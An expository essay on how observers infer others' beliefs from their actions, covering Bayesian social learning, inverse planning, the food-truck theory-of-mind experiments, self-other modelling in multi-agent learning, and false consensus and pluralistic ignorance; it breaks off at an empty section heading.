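# Inferring beliefs from observed behaviour among similar agents that do not communicate

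## What can an action reveal about a belief?

People and animals often learn what others believe by watching what they do. A walker who sees everyone ahead turn back supposes that something blocks the path, though nobody has said so. Observers infer the belief from the behaviour, and often then infer the fact that the belief is about. Economists study this as social learning. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the capacity to work out another's beliefs and desires from behaviour, and biologists speak of animals using social information.

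*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the economic theory, describes patients waiting for a transplant who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. The later patients take the earlier refusals as evidence that the kidney is poor. The earlier patients don't have to tell them anything for this to happen, and some may have refused for reasons unrelated to the kidney.

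### The basic terms

One example introduces most of the vocabulary. A fair coin toss decided whether the inside of a box is red or blue. The colour is the *state*, the unknown fact that the agents hold beliefs about. Ann cannot open the box, but she can run a test that gives the right colour 70% of the time. Only she sees the result, so it is her *private signal*. Other agents run their own equally accurate tests, and errors are independent across tests. Each agent then bets on a colour and wins a fixed prize if the bet is right. This is the simplest model in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, with the accuracy set at 70%.

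Before the test, Ann gives red a probability of 0.50, which is her *prior*. Suppose the test comes out red. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the prior for each colour by the probability of a red result if that colour is the true one. This gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for red and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for blue. Ann's revised probability of red, her *posterior*, is red's share of the total, 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. The other agents also know about the coin toss and start from 0.50. When agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed, economists say that they have a *common prior*.

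Ann's *policy* is the rule she uses to turn her observations into an action. Here the rule is to bet on the more likely colour. A policy can include chance, such as tossing a coin when two options look equally good.

The example also assumes that the coin toss, the accuracy of the tests and the policy are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it openly, each knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows. These extra layers matter when inferences form a chain. Carol must know how Ann bets to learn from Ann's bet. If Carol then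 places her own bet after watching Ann, Dan must know what Carol knew about Ann to learn from it.

### What a bet is worth

Carol has not run a test yet. She sees Ann bet on red and knows Ann's policy. Ann would have bet on red after a red result, which would have put her probability of red at 0.70, and on blue after a blue result, which would have put it at 0.30. So Ann's test must have come out red, and Carol can update as if she had seen the result herself. Her posterior for red is 0.70, the same as Ann's.

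Several bets are easier to combine using *log odds*, because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. The log odds of red are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of red to the probability of blue. Even chances give log odds of 0, and a probability of 0.70 for red gives ln(0.70/0.30), about 0.85.

Suppose Bob, who hasn't seen Ann's bet, runs his own test and also bets on red. The chance that both tests come out red is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the box is red and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is blue. Since the two colours started out equally likely, Carol's posterior for red is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.49/0.58, about 0.845. In log odds, she has added 0.85 twice, which comes to 1.69 when rounded only at the end. If Bob had bet on blue, his bet would have cancelled Ann's and left Carol at 0.50. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, only the difference between the numbers of red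 and blue bets matters in this model, so six red bets and four blue ones give Carol the same posterior as two red bets and no blue ones.

| Independent bets on red minus bets on blue | Log odds of red | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 0.967 |

Anyone who saw both red bets could arrive at 0.845. This is the *public belief*, the probabilities that anyone could compute from what all agents can see, including each other's actions. If Carol then runs her own test, she adds its result in the same way. A red result raises her probability to 0.927, and a blue one lowers it back to 0.70.

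These calculations hold only if Ann and Bob bet independently. If Bob had watched Ann first and his own test had come out blue, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled, and he might have tossed a coin. Carol then could not be sure what his test showed. A sequence of such bets can end in an information cascade, in which each agent rationally ignores their private signal and copies earlier actions.

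Ann's bet is also a perfect substitute for her test result only because there are two possible results and each leads to a different bet. If tests varied in quality, a bet on red would show Carol that Ann thought red more likely, but not how confident she was.

An action reveals a belief only to the extent that a different belief would have led to a different action. This also depends on the available options. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a variant, again with 70% accuracy, in which agents pick a number and the penalty is the square of its distance from the true state, which is either 0 or 1. If only 0 and 1 are available, the first agent follows her private signal, at an expected penalty of 0.3, and an observer can infer the signal from her choice. If ½ is also allowed, she picks it whatever her signal, because that fixes the penalty at 0.25. The observer then learns nothing from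 her choice, although her belief is as firm as before. If she could pick any number, she would pick 0.70 or 0.30, depending on her signal, and her choice would fully reveal her belief.

### Revealing, signalling and telling

Ann bets in order to win the prize. That Carol can learn something from the bet is a by-product, and Ann may not even know that Carol is there. This is *revealing*: behaviour that gives away a belief unintentionally. In *signalling*, an agent chooses its behaviour at least partly so that someone will read it. In *telling*, it sends an explicit message, in words or over some other channel that exists to carry messages. Inference from behaviour covers revealing and signalling. Telling lies outside it, except as a standard of comparison. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here, because a private signal is evidence that an agent receives, while signalling is something that an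 agent does.)

Biologists similarly distinguish signals from cues. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a tiger that scratches high on a tree trunk is signalling its size to other tigers. An injured deer's limp gives a watching wolf a *cue*, which does not benefit the deer. Cartmill compares this distinction with the one the sociologist Erving Goffman drew between the expression a person gives and the expression a person gives off. The match is only rough, because the biological definition depends on what natural selection has shaped and Goffman's depends on a speaker's purpose.

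The distinction affects how much an observer can conclude from the same action. Shafto, Goodman and Frank show this with a small calculation in *Learning from others*. Bob has a box with two buttons, A and B, and a light. He presses both buttons together and the light comes on. Button A alone might have turned it on, or button B alone, or the light might need both.

If Bob pressed at random, the three explanations remain equally likely, at 1/3 each. Suppose instead that he knows how the box works and just wants the light on. If the light needs both buttons, he had to press both. If A alone were enough, he could have pressed either A or the pair, so the probability of pressing the pair was 1/2, and the same goes for B. The probability that the light needs both buttons therefore rises to 1/2, and the other two explanations fall to 1/4 each. If Bob is instead showing a learner how the box works,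 pressing both would be a poor demonstration if one button were enough, because it would leave the learner unsure how the box works. After one round of such reasoning, the probability that the light needs both is about 0.67, and it approaches 1 if teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other.

People adjust their behaviour when they expect an audience. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) report two experiments from work that dates from 2016. In the first, 59 participants moved through a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned one if a partner did well, and that partner would see their moves but did not know the goal. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often participants took the path that best distinguished the true goal from the others. Out of three trials per goal, participants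 whose bonus depended on a partner took that path 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

The second experiment had coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty, and the participants knew which were which. Participants who were doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours and circled at the borders between them. The demonstrators' routes would have looked odd to someone who thought they were just doing the task, but they showed a learner which tiles were safe.

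So signalling can convey more than revealing, but it interferes somewhat with the agent's task. The observer must also distinguish deliberate signals from the ordinary side effects of acting, as Wittner (2026) notes in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of programs that learn by trial and reward to act in a shared environment. Explicit messages avoid this problem. Methods that rely on actions alone need no communication channel and scale well, but they often perform worse.

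### What the observer and the actor must share

Shafto and colleagues open with the example of someone looking for the best coffee in Paris. An obvious tourist buys a cup at one café, and Véronique, a local far from her own neighbourhood, buys one at another. The tourist probably picked his café at random, so his choice is weak evidence that its coffee is good. Véronique probably knows the cafés, so her choice is stronger evidence, unless she was in a hurry and took the nearest one. How much an observer can conclude from a purchase depends on what the observer can assume about the buyer.

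In the betting example Carol assumed a good deal about Ann, and she needed all of it:

- Their goals must match, because an Ann who stands to lose money if the box is red might bet on red as insurance while thinking blue likelier.
- They need the same prior, because an Ann who had started at 0.80 for red would bet on red whatever her test showed (a blue result would only bring her down to 0.63), and Carol would move from 0.50 to 0.70 on no evidence at all.
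- They need the same decision rule, because if Ann's policy is noisy or unknown to Carol, her bet may support a much weaker conclusion than 0.70, or none.
- They must know each other's situation, including what evidence each has and which options are open, because if Ann and Bob had read the same test result, Carol would count one piece of evidence twice and end at 0.845 where 0.70 is right.

Carol would see the same red bet in each of these cases, so she can't tell from the bet alone whether an assumption has failed.

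To infer Ann's belief from her bet, Carol has to know Ann's goals and prior, but she does not have to share them. Sharing them makes the inference easier, because Carol can then ask what she herself would have had to believe to bet as Ann did. This is why similarity between agents matters so much, and why copies of one mind are the extreme case. An observer unlike the actor can still make the inference, but needs a separate account of the actor's aims and habits. That account can be rough. Shafto and colleagues argue that even a guess about the goal is often enough.

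The common prior is the most contested item on the list. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, first published in 1995, Morris (2008) asks why most economic work on differences in information takes a common prior for granted, when economists readily accept that people simply have different tastes. If people can also start from different probabilities without having different evidence, a surprising bet could mean either that the other agent has learned something or that it started from different probabilities than the observer.

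### Beliefs that spread without messages

Where the conditions hold, this kind of inference can pass from one agent to the next. Carol sees Ann bet on red, comes to believe in red, and places her own bet. Dan never saw Ann, but he sees Carol bet, so Ann's evidence influences him without anyone sending a message. A study of tadpoles, *Tutors do not facilitate rapid resource exploitation in temporary tadpole aggregations*, describes a similar process among animals in its introduction. One animal reacts to a predator, its neighbours react to that reaction, and information about the danger may spread through a loose crowd with no lasting social ties. Such spread is not guaranteed, and according to the title, tutors did not help these tadpoles exploit a resource quickly.

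The agents may not need to see each other. Falco (2026), in the theoretical preprint *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, considers teams such as silent hunters or robots with jammed radios. Their opponent reacts to the team as a whole, and each member can learn from that reaction what no member knows alone, provided the opponent has no good reason to hide its reaction. Cutting off messages between agents is therefore not enough to keep their beliefs separate, because information can still pass through what each sees of the others' actions or their effects.

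## How does an observer work backwards from an action to a belief?

Carol could infer Ann's test result from her bet because each result led to a different bet and Ann never bet by mistake. Behaviour is usually harder to interpret, because several beliefs can lead to the same action and people sometimes accidentally act against their own judgement. An observer can still work out what the agent would probably do under each belief it might hold, then use Bayes' rule to see which beliefs best account for what it did.

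### Inverting a policy

Write *b* for a belief that the agent might hold and *a* for the action that the observer sees. The observer starts with P(b), the probability of each belief before the action. She also needs P(a|b), the probability that an agent with belief *b* takes action *a*. This is the agent's policy, written as a set of probabilities. She might get it from long acquaintance, from a theory of how such agents decide, or from a convention that the agents learned together. Bayes' rule then gives

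P(b|a) = P(a|b) × P(b) / Σ P(a|b′) × P(b′)

where the sum runs over every belief b′ that the agent might hold. A policy leads from beliefs to actions and the formula turns it round, so researchers speak of inverting the policy, or of inverse planning when the action is part of a longer plan.

Suppose that Ann follows her test 90% of the time and bets on the other colour 10% of the time, perhaps because she ticks the wrong box on the slip. Before the bet, Carol thinks red and blue test results are equally likely. She therefore gives a red result followed by a red bet a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a blue result followed by a red bet a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. When Ann bets on red, the probability that her test came out red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. Carol is now 90% sure that Ann gives red a probability of 0.70, with a 10% chance that Ann gives it only 0.30.

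To learn about the box itself, Carol averages over the two possibilities: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66. If Ann never slipped, the answer would be 0.70. Slips weaken the evidence from one bet only a little, but the loss grows as bets accumulate. Two independent red bets from people who slip this often raise Carol's estimate to 0.79, compared with 0.845 when nobody slips.

Carol can infer what Ann believes about the box without coming to believe it herself. If Carol knew that Ann's testing kit was broken, and that Ann had no idea, Carol would still be 90% sure that Ann believed in red, but her own probability for red would stay at 0.50.

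### Choices with noise in them

A fixed error rate has an odd consequence. Ann would slip as often when she was almost certain as when she hardly had a view. Most models of this kind use a *softmax* rule instead, under which mistakes become rarer as they become more costly:

P(a|b) ∝ exp(β × U(a, b))

Here U(a, b) is the payoff that an agent with belief *b* expects from action *a*, and β measures how consistently the agent picks the best option. When β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always picks the best one.

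Suppose the prize is 1 and Ann believes the probability of red is 0.70. She then expects 0.70 from a bet on red and 0.30 from a bet on blue, and a β of about 5.5 makes her bet on red 90% of the time, as before. At the same β, she would bet on red 75% of the time if she believed its probability was 0.60, and almost 99% of the time if she believed it was 0.90. Softmax noise can even help an observer who sees many choices, because the observer can infer how confident Ann is from how often she bets on blue. Without noise, she would bet on red every time at any of these levels of confidence.

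Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann (2024), in *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated learners. Each learner chose 40 times between two options, with average payoffs of −10 and +10, and gradually formed an estimate of each. The researchers gave each learner one of three noise levels, set by a parameter β, so that a learner with correct estimates would pick the better option 62%, 82% or 92% of the time. An observing program then inferred the learner's estimates. The program was accurate on average at all three noise levels, and remained so when the researchers hid the choice or the reward on ten of the trials.

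The program's task was relatively easy, though, because it was given the type of learner, had only to estimate the learner's settings, and in most trials received data on rewards as well as choices. The model also kept its own beliefs about the options separate from those it attributed to the learner, which an observer must do if the agent it watches may be wrong.

### The food-truck experiments

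People seem to make such inferences without any arithmetic. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested how closely people's judgements match the Bayesian calculation.

In their main scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this as an animation judge that he likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least. They also judge that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

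Walking takes effort, so a student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the Korean truck. He walks on, which shows that he wants something else more and thinks it may be behind the building. When he then turns away from the Lebanese truck, only the hope of finding the Mexican truck can explain the detour.

The model that Baker and colleagues built, Bayesian theory of mind or BToM, does the same with numbers. In simplified form, for a single action A,

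P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, including which truck is where. V is what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he sees it (B stands for the pair), and D is how much he wants to eat at each truck. The formula's terms, from right to left, cover the probability of each combination of belief, desire and situation before he moves, what he can see from where he stands, how he updates on it by Bayes' rule, and how he would then act. Actions follow a softmax rule, with a small penalty for every step. The calculation weighs each combination in a grid of possible beliefs and desires by how well it explains the path.

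The observer infers the student's desires and beliefs jointly, so a conclusion about one changes the conclusion about the other. The researchers do not claim that people hold every combination in mind at once. An observer might guess the desires first and then use them to work out the beliefs.

In the first experiment, sixteen participants watched the scenarios and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot when he set out. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios, which varied the buildings, the trucks, the starting point and the path. They excluded five others in which no combination of belief and desire would make the path sensible.

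The second experiment reversed the task. Its 176 participants knew that the student preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but they couldn't see where the three carts stood. They had to infer the locations from his path, knowing that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, he looked at the north spot, went on to the west spot, then returned north and ate there. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have looked for the Afghan cart in the east. He turned back instead, so the west cart must have been the Afghan one, and it must have been closed.

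Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes the student already knows where everything is. NoCost assumes walking takes him no effort. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts people's judgements from the direction he moves. The numbers below are correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The researchers set each model's parameters on some of the scenarios and tested it on the others.

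| Model | Desires, experiment 1 | Beliefs, experiment 1 | Cart locations, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Averaging over similar scenarios raised BToM's correlations in the first experiment to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Belief ratings varied more than desire ratings and were more sensitive to small changes in the layout of the buildings, as BToM predicted.

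The results for TrueBelief and NoCost show how much an observer loses by leaving out one part of the agent's reasoning. NoCost, which ignores the effort of walking, was nearly useless for inferring beliefs, because a detour is weak evidence of a belief if it takes no extra effort. MotionHeuristic, however, did as well as BToM on beliefs in the first experiment, even though it doesn't represent beliefs. It had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within them, but the correlation alone doesn't separate the two models. The second experiment separates them more clearly, because MotionHeuristic reached a correlation of only 0.61 there, even with 48 fitted weights.

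These correlations measure agreement between the model and human observers. They do not show that the observers inferred beliefs correctly, since the student was an animated triangle with no beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in areas where people don't. Most people plan well when walking to food, but observers could expect equally good planning in investments or medical decisions, where that expectation would mislead them.

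In *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) object to the assumption that agents maximise their expected payoff and that observers calculate probabilities exactly, because people often do neither. The observer in their model stores the paths it has seen as memories, gives more weight to recent and frequent ones, and blends them to predict an agent's next move and its goal. They report that its predictions agree well with those of human observers. A cruder method may therefore lead an observer to much the same conclusions as Bayes' rule, at least in familiar settings.

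### Using one's own policy as the model

The hardest part of the inversion to compute is P(a|b). The observer has to work out what the agent would do under each belief, and for agents that plan ahead with incomplete information, this is generally infeasible to compute exactly. An observer who resembles the agent can use her own decision-making process instead, since it is roughly similar to the agent's. She supposes a belief she does not hold and works out what she would do if she held it.

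Carol, for instance, can imagine each test result in turn and note how she would bet. When she sees Ann bet red, she can work out what she herself would have to believe to make that bet. She doesn't need a theory of how people bet to do this.

*Simulation theory* is the philosophical view that people generally understand each other in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces its modern form to two 1986 papers, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal. The standard example is a chess player who predicts her opponent's move by imagining herself on the other side of the board. She runs her own decision-making "off-line", using pretended beliefs and goals, so it produces an imagined decision rather than an actual move. The rival view, *theory-theory*, is that people rely on stored knowledge about how minds work.

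The chess player reasons forwards, from her opponent's position to the next move. To work back from a move to a belief, she would have to try out several beliefs and see which of them produced the move. Simulation therefore gives her P(a|b), the probability of an action given a belief. To finish applying Bayes' rule, she must combine this with an estimate of how likely each belief was beforehand.

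Simulation theorists disagree about how the result of a simulation becomes a judgement about someone else. In Alvin Goldman's account, the observer simulates the other's state, identifies her own simulated state by introspection, and then attributes a state of that type to the other. Gordon thinks that introspection is unnecessary. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys television, Gordon's observer imagines being Tom and asks, from Tom's point of view, whether Fido enjoys television. She takes her answer to be what Tom believes.

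Many simulation theorists accept that people also use general knowledge. Someone who knows that Jimmy is always happy when he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can conclude that he is happy without imagining anything. The essay *Folk Psychology* (2011) goes much further. It rejects Gordon and Goldman's arguments and concludes that simulation theory is very implausible on the available evidence.

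What each method requires matters more here than which one people actually use. A theory of other minds can cover any kind of agent, but somebody has to acquire it first. Simulation needs almost no information about the other agent if that agent works the way the observer does, but an observer who overestimates the similarity will confidently reach wrong conclusions.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built the shortcut into artificial agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents play two-player games on a grid. Both players see the whole board, but neither knows the other's goal, and they cannot send messages. Each agent estimates the other player's goal by looking for the one that would have led it to make the same moves itself.

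In Self Other-Modeling (SOM), each agent has a neural network that takes in the board, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability for every possible move. To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same network with the roles swapped, putting its guess at the other's goal where its own goal would normally go. It then adjusts the guess, usually ten times per turn, so that the network gives a higher probability to the move the other player just made. The agent uses the updated guess to choose its own next move.

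The experiments compared SOM with three alternatives. One ignored the other player's goal, one also learned to predict the other player's next move, and one had a separate network for that prediction. A fourth version, which was told the other player's true goal, showed how well an agent could do with perfect information.

In the coin game, each player has one of three colours as a target. The pair's shared reward is the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins they collect in the two target colours, minus the square of the number they collect in the third. A pair that collects four coins in each target colour and none in the third earns 16 + 16 = 32. A pair that collects four in one target colour, two in the other and two in the third earns 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. Players therefore gain a good deal by working out their partner's colour.

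SOM agents picked up clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the useless third colour. The three alternatives picked up about equal numbers of each. Two of them predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but did not learn from this which coins to take.

In the recipe game, players competed for scarce ingredients. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against the three alternatives, which won about 15–20%. The version with perfect information beat SOM by a wide margin, so SOM missed a good deal of useful information. SOM's advantage was smaller in the door game, where one player had to stand on a switch to hold open the door that the other needed. An agent could use itself as a model of its partner only after learning to play both roles, and it needed more moves to identify the partner's goal.

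Across the three games, SOM settled on the right goal and kept it until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes. When it got the goal right in the coin and recipe games, it usually did so within five steps. Raileanu and colleagues describe the assumption that the other player is just like oneself as a first approximation and leave departures from it to later work.

SOM infers goals. Its agents see the whole board, so there are no hidden facts about it for them to form beliefs about. The same procedure would recover a belief if the observer held the goal fixed and adjusted the belief instead, but inferring both at once is much harder.

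### One action, many explanations

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe Harold, who crosses the campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may want a book and falsely believe that the library opens on Sundays. He may be almost sure that it is closed but need the book so badly that he goes anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. When he wants a book, a stronger desire for it can lead him to make the same walk even if he is less confident that the library is open.

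Ann's bet has the same problem. Carol took it to mean that Ann thought red likelier, but that depends on what Ann wanted and how she chose:

| Ann thinks likelier | Ann wants to | Ann picks the option she expects to be | Her bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | win | better for her | Red |
| Blue | lose | better for her | Red |
| Blue | win | worse for her | Red |
| Red | lose | worse for her | Red |

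Observing more bets may not reveal what Ann believes, because an Ann who reads every test backwards and wants to lose would bet just as the ordinary Ann does. After a red result, the ordinary Ann gives red a probability of 0.70, so she expects to win a bet on red with that probability. The other Ann gives red 0.30, so she expects a bet on red to lose with probability 0.70, which is what she wants. Both expect the same payoff from every bet, so they will always choose each bet with the same probability, even under a softmax rule.

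Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them. They split a person into a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. Biases, limited foresight and false beliefs are all part of the planner. The observer sees only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case for it, in which it already knows the whole policy and could learn nothing from further watching.

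They then prove in one line that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function. Someone who spends every evening at the piano might love music, hate it, or care about nothing, depending on which planner the observer assumes.

A natural reply is that such planners are absurd, and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such description must be enough to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

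- The person values nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person values doing whatever the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person disvalues doing whatever the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd account needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. A sensible account needs much more, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the absurd accounts. It also can't separate a sensible account from its exact opposite, in which the person has the reverse desires and pursues them in reverse, because the opposite account adds little more than two minus signs.

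The results about short descriptions hold for programming languages in which the operations involved are easy to express, but someone could construct an artificial language in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with evidence about the variety of human biases and the disagreement over what counts as rational. The one-line proof is enough to show that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants, and it doesn't depend on that evidence.

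People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. BToM likewise assumes that its students want lunch, dislike walking and choose sensibly most of the time. Without these assumptions, an observer could infer neither a belief nor a desire from a student's path round the building.

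### What known goals settle

An observer can infer an agent's belief from its action if she knows what the agent wants and how it chooses. If Carol knows that Ann wants to win, she can rule out the two explanations in which Ann wants to lose. If she also knows that Ann picks the option she expects to be better, the only explanation left is that Ann thinks red is likelier. Carol needs to know both, because if Ann wanted to win but reliably picked the option she expected to be worse, she would bet on red while believing blue was likelier. Similar agents can learn both from their own case. If Ann has Carol's goals and decides as Carol does, Carol's own policy already combines the two, so Ann's belief is the only unknown.

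In the second food-truck experiment, participants knew the student's preferences and could assume that he searched sensibly, so his path was evidence about what he had seen.

Carol can sometimes learn about the box without settling what Ann believes. If she has watched many boxes being opened, she may have noticed that when Ann bets red, the box is red 70% of the time. This holds for both the ordinary Ann and the mirror-image Ann, who reads tests backwards and wants to lose. Carol can therefore use Ann's record to judge how far to trust her next bet, even though she can't use it to work out which Ann is betting.

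More often an observer knows the possible goals but not which agent has which. Suppose half the people at the betting table are loyal to red, perhaps because it is their team's colour, and bet on it whatever their tests show. The other half always bet on the colour their tests indicate. Carol knows the proportions but can't tell which group each person belongs to.

If the box is red, a random person bets on red with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If it is blue, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. After seeing one red bet, Carol believes the box is red with probability 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or about 0.57. Her belief changes little because two out of three red bets come from loyalists, whose bets carry no information. Only someone who follows the test bets on blue, so after seeing one blue bet she still believes the box is blue with probability 0.70.

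| Carol sees | Everyone follows the test | Half always bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| A bet on red | 0.70 for red | 0.57 for red |
| A bet on blue | 0.70 for blue | 0.70 for blue |

Three independent red bets and one blue bet now leave Carol with a probability of about 0.49 for red, so the blue bet slightly outweighs the three red ones. Simply following the majority would mislead her.

If Carol could watch the same person bet on a series of new boxes, she would soon know which kind of person it was. One blue bet would rule out loyalty to red, and five red bets in a row would make it 97% likely. Watching works for Carol, but not for Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because Carol has only two possible policies to choose between and they lead to different bets.

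## What happens when the observer misjudges how similar the others are?

An observer who uses herself as a model of other people can assume that they share her tastes and habits when they don't, or that they differ from her when they are much the same. In some settings a small mistake of either kind leads to a small error about the world, but in others it can leave a whole population certain of something false.

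### Taking oneself as typical

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk round campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still receive course credit. After deciding, they estimated what share of students would agree to wear the board. The 48 who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and the 32 who had refused estimated 33%, so each group thought most people would choose as it had.

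People tend to think their own choice is more common than people who choose differently think it is, which is called the *false consensus effect*. The effect also appeared when 320 students read about one of four imaginary dilemmas, though the gap was smaller. Students who chose the first option estimated on average that 66% of their peers would choose it too, while those who rejected it estimated that 49% would choose it.

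The sandwich-board students also rated the personalities of two people, one who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had themselves refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the person who refused. An observer who does this may attribute an unfamiliar action to an odd personality and overlook the possibility that the other person knows something she doesn't.

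Part of the false consensus effect may come from people picturing the options differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects for questions that leave more room for interpretation. Someone who imagines friendly laughter and someone who imagines jeering face different choices, but each may assume that everyone else faces the choice she has in mind.

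The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that much of this is sound reasoning. Suppose a student has no idea what share *p* of students would wear the board, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her first estimate is therefore 1/2. She then finds that she would wear it herself. If she is a random draw from the student body, her own choice is a sample of one, and a student drawn at random would be willing with probability *p*. Bayes' rule therefore weights each possible share by *p*, and her new estimate is

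∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A student who would refuse arrives at 1/3 by the same method. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, slightly more than the gap in the sandwich-board study, and neither has made a mistake. Dawes (1999) later gave the general reason. Correlation is symmetric, so if the frequency of a choice in a population helps to predict what one member does, then one member's choice helps to predict the frequency.

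But a person's own choice should count for no more than anyone else's. Suppose the student also learns what 20 random others chose, and 10 of them agreed to wear the board. Her estimate should be 52% (12/23) if she would wear it and 48% (11/23) if she wouldn't, a gap of about 4 points instead of 33.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether people discount their own case in this way. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and then what percentage of adults would agree. The students tended to overestimate the percentage for statements they agreed with themselves. The correlation between a student's agreement with a statement and the error in their estimate averaged 0.16. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the correct percentage after each estimate reliably reduced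 it.

In a second experiment, students' own answers influenced their estimates more than another person's answer did. In a third, some bias remained even when 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. Dawes was right that one's own inclination is evidence about others, but people give it more weight than a sample of one deserves. The right weight depends on how alike the group is, and in a group known to be unanimous, one member's choice would be enough to infer everyone else's.

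### Taking oneself as the exception

The opposite mistake is called *pluralistic ignorance*. Suppose a lecturer asks whether there are any questions, and nobody speaks even though every student is lost. Each student knows she is keeping quiet out of embarrassment, but takes the others' silence as a sign that they have understood.

Suppose a student who is lost in class initially thinks that each classmate has a 50% chance of being lost too. Lost students in this class, including her, speak up only 10% of the time, but she thinks the others would speak up 80% of the time. Students who have understood stay silent. When a classmate says nothing, she puts the probability that he is lost at 0.5 × 0.2/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.17. If she had assumed that he was as shy as she is, she would have put it at 0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.47, which is close to her initial estimate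 of 0.5.

She would have avoided this mistake by using her own policy as the model, although doing so misled the students with the sandwich boards. The two mistakes can also occur together. False consensus means that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who choose differently do, and both groups' estimates can be too low. Ross and colleagues give the example of child abuse, which abusive parents and other parents might both underestimate, even if the abusive parents' estimates were higher.

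### How a small mistake can grow

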